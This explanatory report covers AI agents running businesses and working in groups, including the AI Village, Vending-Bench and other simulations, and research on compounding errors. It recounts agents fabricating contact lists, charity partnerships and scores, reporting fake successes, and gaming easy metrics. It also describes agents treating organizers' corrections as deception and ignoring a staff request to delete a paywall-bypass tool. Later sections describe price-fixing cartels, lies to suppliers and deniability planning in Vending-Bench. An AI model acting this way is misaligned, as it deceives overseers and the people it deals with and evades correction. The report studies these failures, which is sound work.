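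According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, an agent writes down what to keep after about every 40 actions, then starts afresh with its notes and the latest messages. When the notes get too long, the agent has to shorten them, and sometimes loses something important. For example, it might stop recording that it has a Twitter account and never post there again.

The village began with four agents running for two hours each weekday. It had 11 by early 2026 and 22 by July, and a chart from November lists 38. The working day has grown to eight hours. At first, anyone watching online could join the chat, and viewers rescued the agents, sent them on random errands and trolled them. The organizers closed the chat to viewers during 2025. By June 2026 they were sending only one to four steering messages in a typical week.

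### Results in 2025

The figures below come from the AI Village organizers' review of the year and from AI Digest's timeline. Claude models write the timeline's summaries, and AI Digest warns that these may be inaccurate.

| Goal | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raise money for charity | 38 days | $1,984 |
| Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people | 33 days | 23 people came to a park in San Francisco |
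| Run competing merchandise stores | 20 days | About $200 in sales; the best store made $126 profit |
| Run an experiment on human subjects | 12 days | 39 participants, no control condition |
| Reduce global poverty | 12 days | A working benefits checker, no known users |
| Write a newsletter | 1 week | 98 subscribers for the most popular one |

Viewers helped with the first two goals through the chat. Later the agents worked almost entirely by themselves, but many of their customers and readers still came from the audience. The sales and subscriptions therefore partly reflect the village's fame, and an unknown group of agents would probably have sold less.

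The experiment failed at the planning stage. The agents wanted to learn how an AI's personality affects people's trust in it. Their early design had 90 conditions and needed a laboratory and over 200 people. They scaled it down to 126 participants but recruited 39. Then they discovered that they had never built the different versions they meant to compare, so they couldn't have answered their question even with all 126 participants.

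The poverty goal shows how a small technical problem could stop the whole group. According to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 built a website that checks which benefits a person can claim, covering more than 15 programs in six countries. The agents emailed over 50 organizations about it and got one polite refusal, some automatic replies and nothing else of substance. They spent the last day trying to add two missing spaces to a configuration file. They knew what to change, but none could log in to upload the correction before the deadline. Charities often take weeks to answer, so a 12-day goal was a harsh test, and the agents left even less time for replies by waiting until the second week to send the emails.

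Newer models were steadier and faster. During the summer's merchandise contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro attributed its own misclicks to a broken computer for two weeks and published a plea for help. Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks. Claude Opus 4.5 worked about twice as fast as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It completed 15 chess games in a tournament and 18 exhibits for an online museum, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 8 of each.

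### False beliefs that spread

While the agents were planning the party for 100 people, o3, an OpenAI model, told the others about a 93-name contact list that did not exist. The other agents believed o3, which cost each of them more than eight hours, about a sixth of the time the goal ran. The organizers explain that when o3 couldn't find real data, it often made up plausible placeholders, then forgot that it had made them up. They eventually removed o3 because it kept misleading the other agents.

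An agent running alone can make the same mistake, but in a group the others' agreement makes it harder to correct. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes how agents spent a day searching for a document that one of them had imagined. When the organizers told them it didn't exist, the agents took this as an attempt to deceive them. One agent later wrote a history praising the group for trusting "their collective experience over official pronouncements". This is worrying for anyone who hopes to keep agents in check by correcting them, because the agents trusted their own logs over the organizers' statement, even though the logs showed only that they had searched.

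False claims also reached outsiders. During the poverty goal and a later one about a puzzle game, Claude agents tried to send roughly 300 emails, most of which contained made-up claims about partnerships with charities or the game's popularity. Only a few dozen arrived, because the rest went to addresses that didn't exist.

One of these fabrications began with the refusal from Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that the charity found their benefits checker useful, and decided to mention it in future emails. By the end they were telling people that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of over 100 million people and had cut screening time by 90%. The agents may not have planned to lie. If a note leaves out the refusal, the agent writing the next email starts from a false premise and only has to exaggerate a little.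 The organizers found 64 cases in which an agent wrote that it would make something up and then did so, but agents made most of the false claims without first writing that they would.

The organizers then told the agents not to send unsolicited messages, and by spring 2026 they required approval for each one. Agents often overestimated how much strangers would value hearing from them. On Christmas Day 2025, for example, the goal was to perform acts of kindness. Willison traced how Claude Opus 4.5 found the email address of Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, in the record of a code change to thank him. Some recipients considered such messages spam.

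### More capable models, less money

In spring 2026 the organizers repeated the fundraiser with the best models then available. The agents built a 29-page campaign site for Doctors Without Borders, made videos and wrote two games. AI Digest puts the total at $510 from 17 donors, about a quarter of the 2025 figure. By June the village cost around $10,000 a month to run, so the donations would have covered little more than one weekday of operation.

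In AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026), the organizers attribute the drop in donations partly to a smaller audience. Most donations in 2025 came from people who were following the agents, and fewer people followed them in 2026. Viewers could no longer talk to the agents, and an AI-run fundraiser was less of a novelty because many people now used agents at work. The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents. On ClawPrint, a blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

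The agents also misjudged their progress. For weeks they believed that the 2025 total was $232, a figure from one agent's fundraising page, and celebrated beating it until an organizer corrected them. Kozobarich adds that the agents worried people wouldn't trust an AI-run campaign and put more effort into proving that their donation links were genuine than into finding donors. Some of their best ideas came from one supporter, Minuteandone, who told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel and suggested making a game. Minuteandone also pointed out that the campaign's automatic thank-you letters were misleading because no agent had written them personally.

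The drop from $1,984 to $510 is poor evidence that the models got worse at fundraising, because the audience, the chat and the rules on contacting people all changed. It is better evidence that the newer agents' greater ability, such as making a video or a website quickly, wasn't enough to replace the lost audience. Luna and Mona also didn't find replacements for the curious customers who stopped coming. The approval rule made it harder for the newer agents to find a new audience, but they chose to talk mainly to other agents.

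### A park and a party

Two other goals from 2026 show how much the agents depended on people. In February they had five days to get a park cleaned. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* reports 13 sign-ups, ten for a park in the Bronx and three for one in San Francisco. The agents used public complaint records to choose parks that needed cleaning, and wrote articles that attracted some of these volunteers. But their documents gave an address for the Bronx park that would have sent people to another park three miles away. An agent noticed on the fourth day, and the group corrected dozens of files.

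Nobody answered the agents' formal requests for human helpers. A woman named Alice found the project online, promoted it and recruited a group for the Bronx. Someone using her account name had already cleaned a park in Philadelphia, where the agents had planned nothing, and sent them photographs.

In June, the agents had six days to hold an event in San Francisco, compared with 33 days in 2025, but they now had an experienced event organizer, Larissa Schiavo. Schiavo proposed the venue, signed the rental agreement, did the shopping, tested the equipment and ran the evening. The agents wrote the schedule, made the handouts and built web games for the guests. Claude Fable 5 tested the plans by pretending to be a shy guest, and found that one activity would leave people stuck.

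More than 70 people said they would come to the event, but only 15 did, according to AI Digest. Free events usually have some no-shows, but rarely as many as four in five. The agents also struggled to keep up with a live audience. Claude Opus 4.8 missed its first cue by over a minute because it was rewriting its notes, and Kimi K2.6 missed two cues. When a guest held up a coat hanger, three agents confidently misidentified it, one as a utility knife, another as a piece of cloth and the third as a blank white rectangle.

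### When several agents are better than one

In a few experiments, the organizers had a single agent pursue one of the village's goals, and it was typically about as effective as the whole village. In the full village, much of the agents' effort duplicated or undid other agents' work. Before the June event, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both answered a request for the same one-page guide, and similar duplication happened several times that day. Strong agents also lost time because of weak ones, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro's complaints about its computer led others to suspect that theirs were faulty too.

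Agents in groups also encourage one another to expand plans unchecked. Kozobarich recounts that when the agents could ask people for help in the physical world, Claude Opus 4 proposed a global artwork visible from a satellite, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scaled this back to a scavenger hunt. Each agent then praised the last suggestion and added another, and within five minutes the hunt had become a worldwide project with buried time capsules, environmental sensors and an analytics dashboard. AI Digest reports that the agents later spent two full days failing to share a working form for the project.

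Sharing information helped when the agents could easily tell whether a tip was good. In a contest to complete as many computer games as possible, agents told the others which games they were beating. Those who copied them scored higher than they would have alone, because agents without the chat tended to stick with the first game they tried. Helping rivals defeated the purpose of the contest, but this kind of sharing would be useful in most businesses.

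AI Digest's *Claude Opus 5* shows that other agents agreed to 95% of Opus 5's 214 requests and carried out 92%. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are almost the same. Getting other agents to follow instructions is therefore not the main problem, but agents that agree to nearly everything will also help with bad plans. Opus 5 itself agreed to only 64% of the 36 requests it received.

The agents were just as agreeable towards a boss they had made themselves. In AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader*, the organizers asked five agents to create a leader by training an existing model on extra examples. The agents first chose a model too small to use most of the village's tools. On the third day, the organizers told them to use the most capable model available, so they switched to a copy of Kimi K2.6. They trained it on 22 examples, although even a simple change in behaviour usually needs hundreds.

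The new leader told the others to build a dashboard of village statistics, then pushed them through 20 hours of work over five days with messages full of capital letters. The others praised it throughout. They could have voted it out at any time, but the organizers suspect that its orders never to pause left them no time to consider this. When the organizers asked separate copies of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash what makes a good leader, they argued against micromanagement. Here again, the models could describe good management but didn't practise it. The agents may also have treated the goal as an exercise and done the minimum, which would explain the small model and the limited training data.

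### Four months of separate goals

From 6 July to 6 November 2026, the organizers gave each agent its own goal, which removed most of the need to coordinate. One of the best results came from Claude Opus 5, which began with word puzzles before a human reassigned it to mathematics. There it disproved about 480 conjectures, many of them generated by computer programs. According to AI Digest, it also retracted 15 incorrect results.

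Other agents made this work more reliable. When Opus 5 published a result in October, four agents ran its checking program and found no problem, but two others read the code and found two defects. Rerunning the program can only confirm that it gives the same answer, while reading it can reveal that it tests the wrong thing. Later, GPT-6.1 Terra pointed out a counterexample that Opus 5 had missed because its search started with graphs of five points and the counterexample had four. This is the clearest case in the village of a group doing better than an individual, and the agents were working on a subject where they could settle disagreements by calculation.

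Goals that needed customers went less well. AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the agent of that name ran a merchandise store that took about 20 orders and made roughly $360 profit in four months, or $90 a month. The best store of 2025 made $126 in 20 days. Fable 5 wrote a fable for each design and corresponded warmly with its buyers. In August it reviewed its own performance and concluded, "I've been optimizing for craft and goodwill, not conversion," but it was still writing fables on the last day.

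Claude Opus 4.5's newsletter had far more readers than in 2025, but its growth stalled. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5* recounts that the newsletter stayed around 1,900 subscribers for months, then passed 2,000 after the agent liked thousands of other people's posts. Most of those subscribers would have joined before the four months began, so work on the goal may have added only one or two hundred.

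Several agents given a hard-to-measure goal pursued a number they could easily raise instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made an animal welfare site with 122,729 pages, far more than any visitor could want. GLM-5.2 catalogued 81,364 patterns in its wellbeing atlas, and Gemini 3.8 Flash recorded more than 54,000 completed "jobs". Kozobarich attributes such behaviour to the lack of a reliable signal that open-ended work is finished. A shop manager can at least roughly judge progress by the bank balance, but an agent that has to improve animal welfare has no similar way to tell when to stop adding pages.

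DeepSeek-V3.2, whose goal was to build relationships with other agents, reported false numbers. It gave itself a score of 98.2, but Opus 4.8 then discovered that seven comments DeepSeek had counted had never appeared online because the posting tool had failed without warning. DeepSeek cut its score to about 30. It later invented more figures, which other agents caught.

There are so many agents that the organizers can't follow everything, and Binksmith says they miss a great deal. In November, a staff member asked Kimi K3 several times to delete a tool it had built to read articles behind paywalls, and AI Digest found no reply in the chat. The agent may have missed the messages, but a company would want to know within minutes, not days, whether an employee had stopped.

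The next shared goal, a live census of the world's AI agents, had more structure. Claude Fable 5.2 was the only leader, and just five named agents could add changes to the main version. The rest had to announce which task they were taking and offer to drop it if someone else had claimed it. They also had to reread the chat first because, according to Opus 5's notes from late November, the leader had twice in a row given the go-ahead while Opus 5 was updating its memory. Many human software teams use similar rules. The rules didn't prevent every mistake, since Opus 4.5 kept adding changes too early and admitted to rounding some of its timestamps.

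### A simulated firm and a real start-up

In December 2024, Frank Xu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University released *TheAgentCompany*, a simulated software firm where one agent at a time attempts 175 office tasks and language models play its colleagues. The best agent at the time, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 24% of the tasks, and one on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about 30% in 2025. One agent couldn't find the colleague it needed in the company chat, so it gave another user that colleague's name. These models are now several generations old, so the scores are mostly of historical interest, but they show that even tasks with a clear end were hard for agents when the village began.

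In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff founded a real start-up, HurumoAI, and staffed it with agents, including its chief executive. Ratliff wrote in *Wired* that the agents reported user tests and product improvements that had never happened. These false reports were saved in the agents' memories, and the agents then treated them as facts. When Ratliff joked about a company retreat, the agents exchanged more than 150 messages planning one and stopped only when they ran out of paid credit. They eventually helped produce a working prototype, a website that wastes time online on the user's behalf. Their meetings became useful once Ratliff could limit how many times each agent spoke.

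## Why do agents that can do each task fail to run the whole business?

Agents fail mainly because they rarely notice their own mistakes in time to fix them. Running a shop takes hundreds of decisions, so even a very reliable agent will get some wrong, and an uncorrected error can spoil many later decisions. Forgetting explains some of the failures, but agents have also failed while their full history was still in their context window, and they have ignored rules they had just written.

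### How small error rates add up

Suppose that running a shop for a season takes 300 important decisions, and an agent gets 99.5% of them right. If its errors are independent, its chance of getting all 300 right is 0.995^300, or about 22%. If the agent also catches and repairs four in five of its errors before they do lasting damage, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 0.5% to 0.1% per decision, and the chance of a season without one rises to about 74%.

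In general, if *e* is the error rate, *r* is the share of errors the agent repairs and *n* is the number of decisions:

chance of no lasting error = (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))^*n*

The table applies this formula to 300 decisions.

| Decisions right first time | No errors repaired | Half repaired | Four in five repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 22% | 55% |
| 99.5% | 22% | 47% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 74% | 86% | 94% |

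Repairing four in five errors helps exactly as much as making a fifth as many errors in the first place, and it may be easier. An agent that checks its storeroom every morning will find most of its ordering mistakes, whereas raising its accuracy from 99.5% to 99.9% may take a better model.

In practice, agents seem to repair far fewer than four in five of their mistakes. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in which agents fixed software, operated computers or analysed biological data. Human annotators marked the first step at which each run went wrong. After that first mistake, agents still completed the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never showed signs of noticing it. When they did notice, they were usually responding to an error message. When nothing was visibly wrong, they caught the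 mistake in only about one run in seven. If the shopkeeper in the example repaired 30% of its errors, its chance of a clean season would be about 35%.

Recovery from errors depended heavily on feedback. The software agents failed to notice the error on their own in 76% of cases, but they still solved 72% of their tasks because failing tests exposed the problem. The agents operating computers usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of their tasks, since they had no similar way to check a fix. A shop gives quick feedback on only some problems. An assistant who can't find the cans in the storeroom will report it at once, but no error message appears when a candle is too expensive or the shop is selling the wrong things.

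### Does one mistake cause the next?

Agents' errors come in clusters. In the software tasks that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In the computer tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. This doesn't prove that one error leads to another, because a difficult task would produce many errors close together anyway.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that separates these explanations. The researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named a word every turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the models' earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth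 turn, although adding the next number was no harder. Sinha and colleagues suspect that this happens because models learn to continue the pattern of a text, so a history full of errors makes another error more likely.

Larger models were just as susceptible, but models trained to reason before answering were not. Most leading agents now reason in this way, so the effect probably explains the failures of 2026 less well than those of early 2025. Reasoning isn't complete protection, though. In one run of Vending-Bench, o3-mini, which also reasons before answering, repeated much the same useless message hundreds of times.

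### The half-life of an agent

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measure of how agents' success declines on longer tasks. It times skilled people on each task, has an agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the agent's success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task the agent can do, not how long it can work unsupervised.

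The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of these results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute's worth of human work, however far it has got, and that a single failure ruins the task. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

chance of success = 0.5^(*t*/*T*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person and *T* is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. It would reach 80% reliability only on tasks that take a person about 19 minutes or less, and 99% reliability only on tasks that take less than a minute. The shopkeeper that gets 99.5% of its decisions right and corrects none of its mistakes has a half-life of about 138 decisions.

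Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data for six models about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. METR had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do 59-minute tasks with 50% reliability and 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability. Ord's model predicts 19 minutes at 80% reliability, which is within the margin of error.

People's results did not fit the curve. They completed about half the tasks that took an hour and a half and over 20% of those that took 12 hours. Ord's paper gives the model's prediction for 12 hours as about 6%, but the formula gives 0.4%, so the gap is wider than the paper's figure implies. One possible reason is that people are better at correcting earlier mistakes. Another is that the data combine people of different ability, and the most capable account for most of the successes on long tasks.

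In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord changed position and accepted a newer analysis in which every model's failure rate falls as the task continues. That would make agents better at very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse at very short ones.

But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curve can't show this, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance for each hour of a hard one. If half its tasks are easy, it gets through the first hour 70% of the time. By then it has failed many of the hard tasks, so it gets through the second hour of the remaining tasks about 76% of the time. Its failure rate appears to fall, though it is constant within every task.

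Zhao's analysis of repeated attempts at the same task suggests that, for five leading models in METR's original data, the failure rate may even rise as a task goes on. This result depends on assumptions that the data can't verify, and it is less clear in METR's newer data. Zhao also points out that the same pattern could appear if the time a task takes humans is only a rough guide to how hard it is for an agent.

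In METR's repeated runs, an agent's failures seem to come largely from particular things it can't do, rather than from bad luck alone. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in all six attempts at about a third and failed in all six at another third. If each attempt had been a coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would have had the same result all six times. An agent running a shop will fail whenever the business requires something it can't do, however careful it is elsewhere.

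An agent's time horizon can't directly show whether it could run a shop for a year. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them separately. A year of shopkeeping falls between a set of separate tasks and one long task, since most days are alike but each depends on earlier orders. One bad order also seldom ruins a shop, whereas Ord's model assumes that any failure is fatal.

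The measurements are also weakest for long tasks. METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took people eight hours or longer, and by May it considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, says that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The trend is more dependable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that different ways of handling human completion times changed the horizons' doubling rate by less than 10%, but could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

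### How much does forgetting explain?

Forgetting is the obvious explanation for some failures, such as Luna's lost attendance policy and Mona's repeat orders, but a larger context window doesn't reliably prevent them. Backlund and Petersson ran Vending-Bench with GPT-4o mini using windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with larger windows did worse. The agents used their notes and databases about equally often at all three sizes, so those with the smallest window weren't compensating by writing more down.

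GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, but a newer test had a similar result. In He, Jain and colleagues' *YC-Bench* (2026), an agent runs a simulated start-up for a year and sees only the last 20 turns of its history, plus a page of its own notes. When the researchers tried longer histories with four models, three did best with 30 turns and one with 20, and each got worse with more. Old, irrelevant details may have distracted them.

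Backlund and Petersson also checked whether agents broke down when their context windows filled up. For each of nine models, they compared the average day it stopped selling with the average day its window filled. The correlation was only 0.167, and they concluded that growing input length could not be the only cause of the breakdowns.

The correlation only weakly supports that conclusion. It rises to about 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose identical average and worst results suggest that its figures come from a single run. Even the higher correlation wouldn't prove that full windows cause breakdowns, since an agent that writes less each day will take longer to fill its window and may also take longer to fail.

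The individual cases are more convincing. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling on day 8 on average, well before its context window filled on day 32, so nothing had dropped out of the window when it stopped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke down long after its window had filled and its input had stopped growing, so longer input can't have been the cause, although an important fact could have dropped out. Most of these agents also began to fail by misreading a delivery date in an email they had just received.

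In YC-Bench, the best predictor of an agent's success was how much it used its notes. Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote its notes about 34 times per run and turned $200,000 into an average of $1.27 million. Better models may also write more notes, so note-taking may not explain all of their success.

Notes also help only if the agent follows them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a correct formula for checking whether its staff could finish a job on time, and a rule to take one job at a time. On the next turn it accepted four jobs without inspecting any, and over the run it averaged about seven at once. Grok 4.20 noted that it had a month of money left, then, with six days left, took a job from a client whose jobs had always failed. The models saw these notes on every turn, so forgetting can't be the reason.

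He and colleagues describe long-term coherence as a chain in which an agent has to notice a fact, record it, find it again and act on it. Luna failed to find its attendance policy, while Sonnet 4.6 failed to act on a rule it could see. Better memory would have helped Luna but probably not Sonnet 4.6.

### Believing a false report

False written records can also mislead agents. After an agent in the AI Village invented a contact list, other agents spent hours looking for it. Anyone might be misled by a colleague's false report, so this isn't necessarily a weakness of language models. But agents seem especially bad at checking their own work. *ReflectPO* (2026) cites a benchmark on which agents were worse at detecting and recovering from their own errors than at recognizing errors from outside.

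The records of failed runs often show no sign of a problem. In 84% of the failed software and computer runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the last step looked correct on its own. Some agents also wrote placeholder results or simulated a finished job, then reported success, so a manager who read only the final report would have no reason to doubt it.

Recording the source of each claim would probably prevent some of these errors. An entry such as "supplier confirmed by email on 3 May" is easier to check than "delivery confirmed". This wouldn't help if the agent invented the email too, unless the software recorded the source itself.

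### Agreeing too easily and waiting too long

Anthropic suspected that Claudius gave so many discounts because its training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests. This is plausible, but none of these experiments isolates the effect of that training. To do so, researchers would have to run the same shop separately with two versions of a model, only one of them trained as a helpful assistant.

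YC-Bench suggests that agents can be exploited even when nobody pressures them. About a third of its clients secretly add work after the agent accepts a job, so the job almost always fails. These clients never flatter or argue with the agent. They only appear in a list, offering good money. Yet half the models accepted their jobs more often than they would have by choosing at random, and failure to spot these clients accounted for 47% of bankruptcies. In two-thirds of runs, the agent's notes contained no list of clients to avoid. When agents running a shop seem too kind, some of that may likewise be a failure to keep track of who has cheated them before.

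Claudius's return to discounts also resembles Sonnet 4.6's behaviour in YC-Bench. Both models stated a sensible rule and then broke it. Pressure from customers probably makes this worse, but it isn't the only cause, because nobody in YC-Bench was asking for a favour.

Some agents have the opposite problem and do too little when nobody has asked them for anything. Backlund and Petersson removed the $2 daily fee from Vending-Bench, which should have made the business easier to run. GPT-4o mini sold no more than before, and seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day instead of trying to make sales.

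Newer models can still be passive. In *AutoVend*, an agent runs 20 simulated machines from one warehouse for 180 days. Claude Sonnet 5.5's machines were completely empty about a quarter of the time, even though the warehouse often had suitable goods. Each refill visit costs 35 yuan, so Sonnet 5.5 may have been trying to save money, but it finished with about half as much as a simple program that refilled the machines every week.

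Reminding an agent to act more often won't necessarily help. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash visited one machine on two consecutive days, paying 35 yuan for the second visit to add four items after the machine had made only about 5 yuan of gross profit. Over the whole run, DeepSeek used its tools more than three times as often as GLM-5.3-Flash but earned less.

### Doing the wrong things well

Sonnet 5.5's results in AutoVend also show that an agent can be good at most parts of a job and still do badly overall. It wasted less stock than any other model, set the best prices for the goods it had, and earned the most gross profit per yuan of stock. But it chose its products poorly and left many machines empty, so it finished with only a third as much as GPT-6.1 Sol. Sol set much worse prices but offered better products and kept its machines full, which mattered far more.

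Learning to judge what matters is hard because an agent running a shop can't easily see what it missed. The accounts show the loss from a crate of expired crisps, but not the sale lost when a customer finds the vending machine empty. Agents may therefore be making the reasonable mistake of focusing on the losses they can see.

METR's newer tests suggest that the weakness extends beyond shops. As Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet they were improving exponentially at tasks with answers that software can check. One explanation is that developers can automatically reward a model for a correct proof or a working program, but not for choosing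 wisely what to work on. If so, poor judgement comes partly from how developers train models, and it may improve if they find a way to train judgement.

### What better tools can and can't fix

Tools work best on mistakes that software can reliably recognize. In one AutoVend run, Kimi K3 tried to send out 49 batches of goods that the warehouse didn't have enough of, and the simulator rejected them all. Showing each product's stock beside the order form would probably have prevented this. Similar tools can show what an item cost, remind the agent on Friday to order Monday's bread, or block a second payment for the same invoice.

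Strong agents increasingly build such tools for themselves. The best agents in Chen and colleagues' simulated software company wrote programs to forecast bills, customer losses and future cash. A program that applies a rule automatically, like GPT-6 Astra's in CoffeeBench, also prevents the agent from ignoring the rule.

Tools help less when an agent has to realize that its own approach is wrong. On day 163 of an AutoVend run, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse had only three. It corrected the mistake at once. Five days later it made the same four requests and corrected them again, although it could have recorded the problem in its notebook. Kimi K3 repeated an order for 21 products six times in five weeks. The last order added 80 units to the 2,158 it already had of a product that hadn't sold in that time. A warning about excess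 stock might have stopped this order, but someone has to foresee each mistake to write a warning for it.

Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern of unnoticed and unrepaired mistakes under all four scaffolds they examined. All four were built for technical work, so one designed for running a shop might do better. But models from several companies have failed to learn from their mistakes, in very different simulations. In 13 of 15 AutoVend runs, daily growth was slower near the end than near the beginning. Changes in the simulated market may explain some of that, but there is little sign that the agents were learning how to run the business.

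A second agent added as a checker often misses mistakes. When Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a run, the best found it in fewer than a third of cases. A much smaller model that they trained for this purpose did better. It also raised success on one set of computer tasks from 81.8% to 90.2% by choosing the most promising of several attempts at each task. An agent running a shop can't repeat the same month several times and keep the best result, but a checker like this could review an order before the agent sends it, when correcting a mistake costs nothing.

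These limits differ between models. GPT-6.1 Sol beat AutoVend's simple program in all three runs, while the other four models lost to the program in every run. All five had the same tools and instructions, so the difference must come from the models.

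## Do agents deceive before they can manage?

Agents could tell simple lies before they could run a business, as the ordering argument predicts. But the more elaborate deceptions came later, mostly from models that were already running simulated shops fairly well. Deception hasn't clearly helped agents make more money. GPT-6 Astra had the top solo score in Vending-Bench in September 2026 and, according to Andon Labs, never lied.

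### What counts as a lie

Most of the evidence comes from Vending-Bench. In a solo run, one model manages a business without rivals, so it can deceive only suppliers and customers. In an arena game, several models run competing vending machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but each still tries to finish with the largest balance. The agents know that their rivals are also AI agents. But they go by human names, so none can tell which model it is dealing with, according to the Japanese site TechFeed.

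Customers in the arena almost always buy from the cheapest machine, which gives the agents a reason to agree on prices instead of undercutting each other. This is price-fixing, which is illegal in the United States. An agent can report a rival to the management, but according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), every report received the same automatic reply and nobody intervened.

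Models often recall prices incorrectly, so a false price isn't necessarily a lie. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose. For example, a wholesaler charged $2.55 for soft drinks, and Grok 4.7 asked it to match a price of $2.45. Two steps later, Grok told another supplier that the first wholesaler charged $2.45. The $2.55 price was still in its context window, so the statement counts as a lie.

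The rule probably misses some lies, because the true figure may have dropped out of the window by the time an agent lies about an old order. It may also count some honest mistakes, since a model can misread a figure that is in its window. Andon Labs set out the rule in September 2026 and may have judged earlier models by a looser standard, so small differences between models tested months apart don't mean much.

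### Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5

Claude Opus 4.6 was the first model in which Andon Labs reported a pattern of deception. In an arena game against Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.5, it proposed that everyone charge $2.50 for soda, crisps and sweets and $3.00 for water. It also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers while keeping its own cheap ones secret, Inc. reports. All three rivals accepted the prices, according to the fan site Claude World.

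Opus 4.6 also lied to suppliers. It told one that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, and got a 40% price cut as a result. But it had bought from competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier.

Earlier Claude models had behaved better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned down collusion because "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains". Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a partial return to that standard in May 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Andon Labs found none of their other deceptions. But when it refused to collude, it seemed to do so mainly because it feared punishment. That reason is less dependable than Sonnet 4.5's, because it disappears when the agent believes it won't be caught.

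Opus 4.8 also earned much less than Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including over $9,000 in one run for a worthless "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty, and in the arena it kept the price of a Coke well above its rivals' even after sales had stopped. It rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times in each run.

Most of these failures have nothing to do with honesty. Bargaining might be an exception, since Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and false quotes may have helped. But Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs set it to reason less at each step. This is probably because its long reasoning had kept filling its context window, which forced it to condense its history more than twice as often and lose information each time. So poor memory probably explains more of its losses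 than good conduct does.

Claude Fable 5, tested in June, went back to deceiving. It told a supplier about a cheaper competing quote that did not exist, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so it could dictate the rival's prices. In five arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

Andon Labs then ran 24 more business simulations of its own, reported in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Fable 5 formed cartels (groups of firms that fix prices) in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If both models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten, so the arena games are a useful second piece of evidence. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but the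 share of its emails that tried to coordinate prices was also more than twice Opus 4.8's.

In one game, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it as "market stabilization" to give itself plausible deniability. It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 avoids whatever is easiest to detect rather than whatever does the most harm. Alternatively, its training may have covered fraud more thoroughly than price agreements between vending machine operators.

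### Eleven broken agreements

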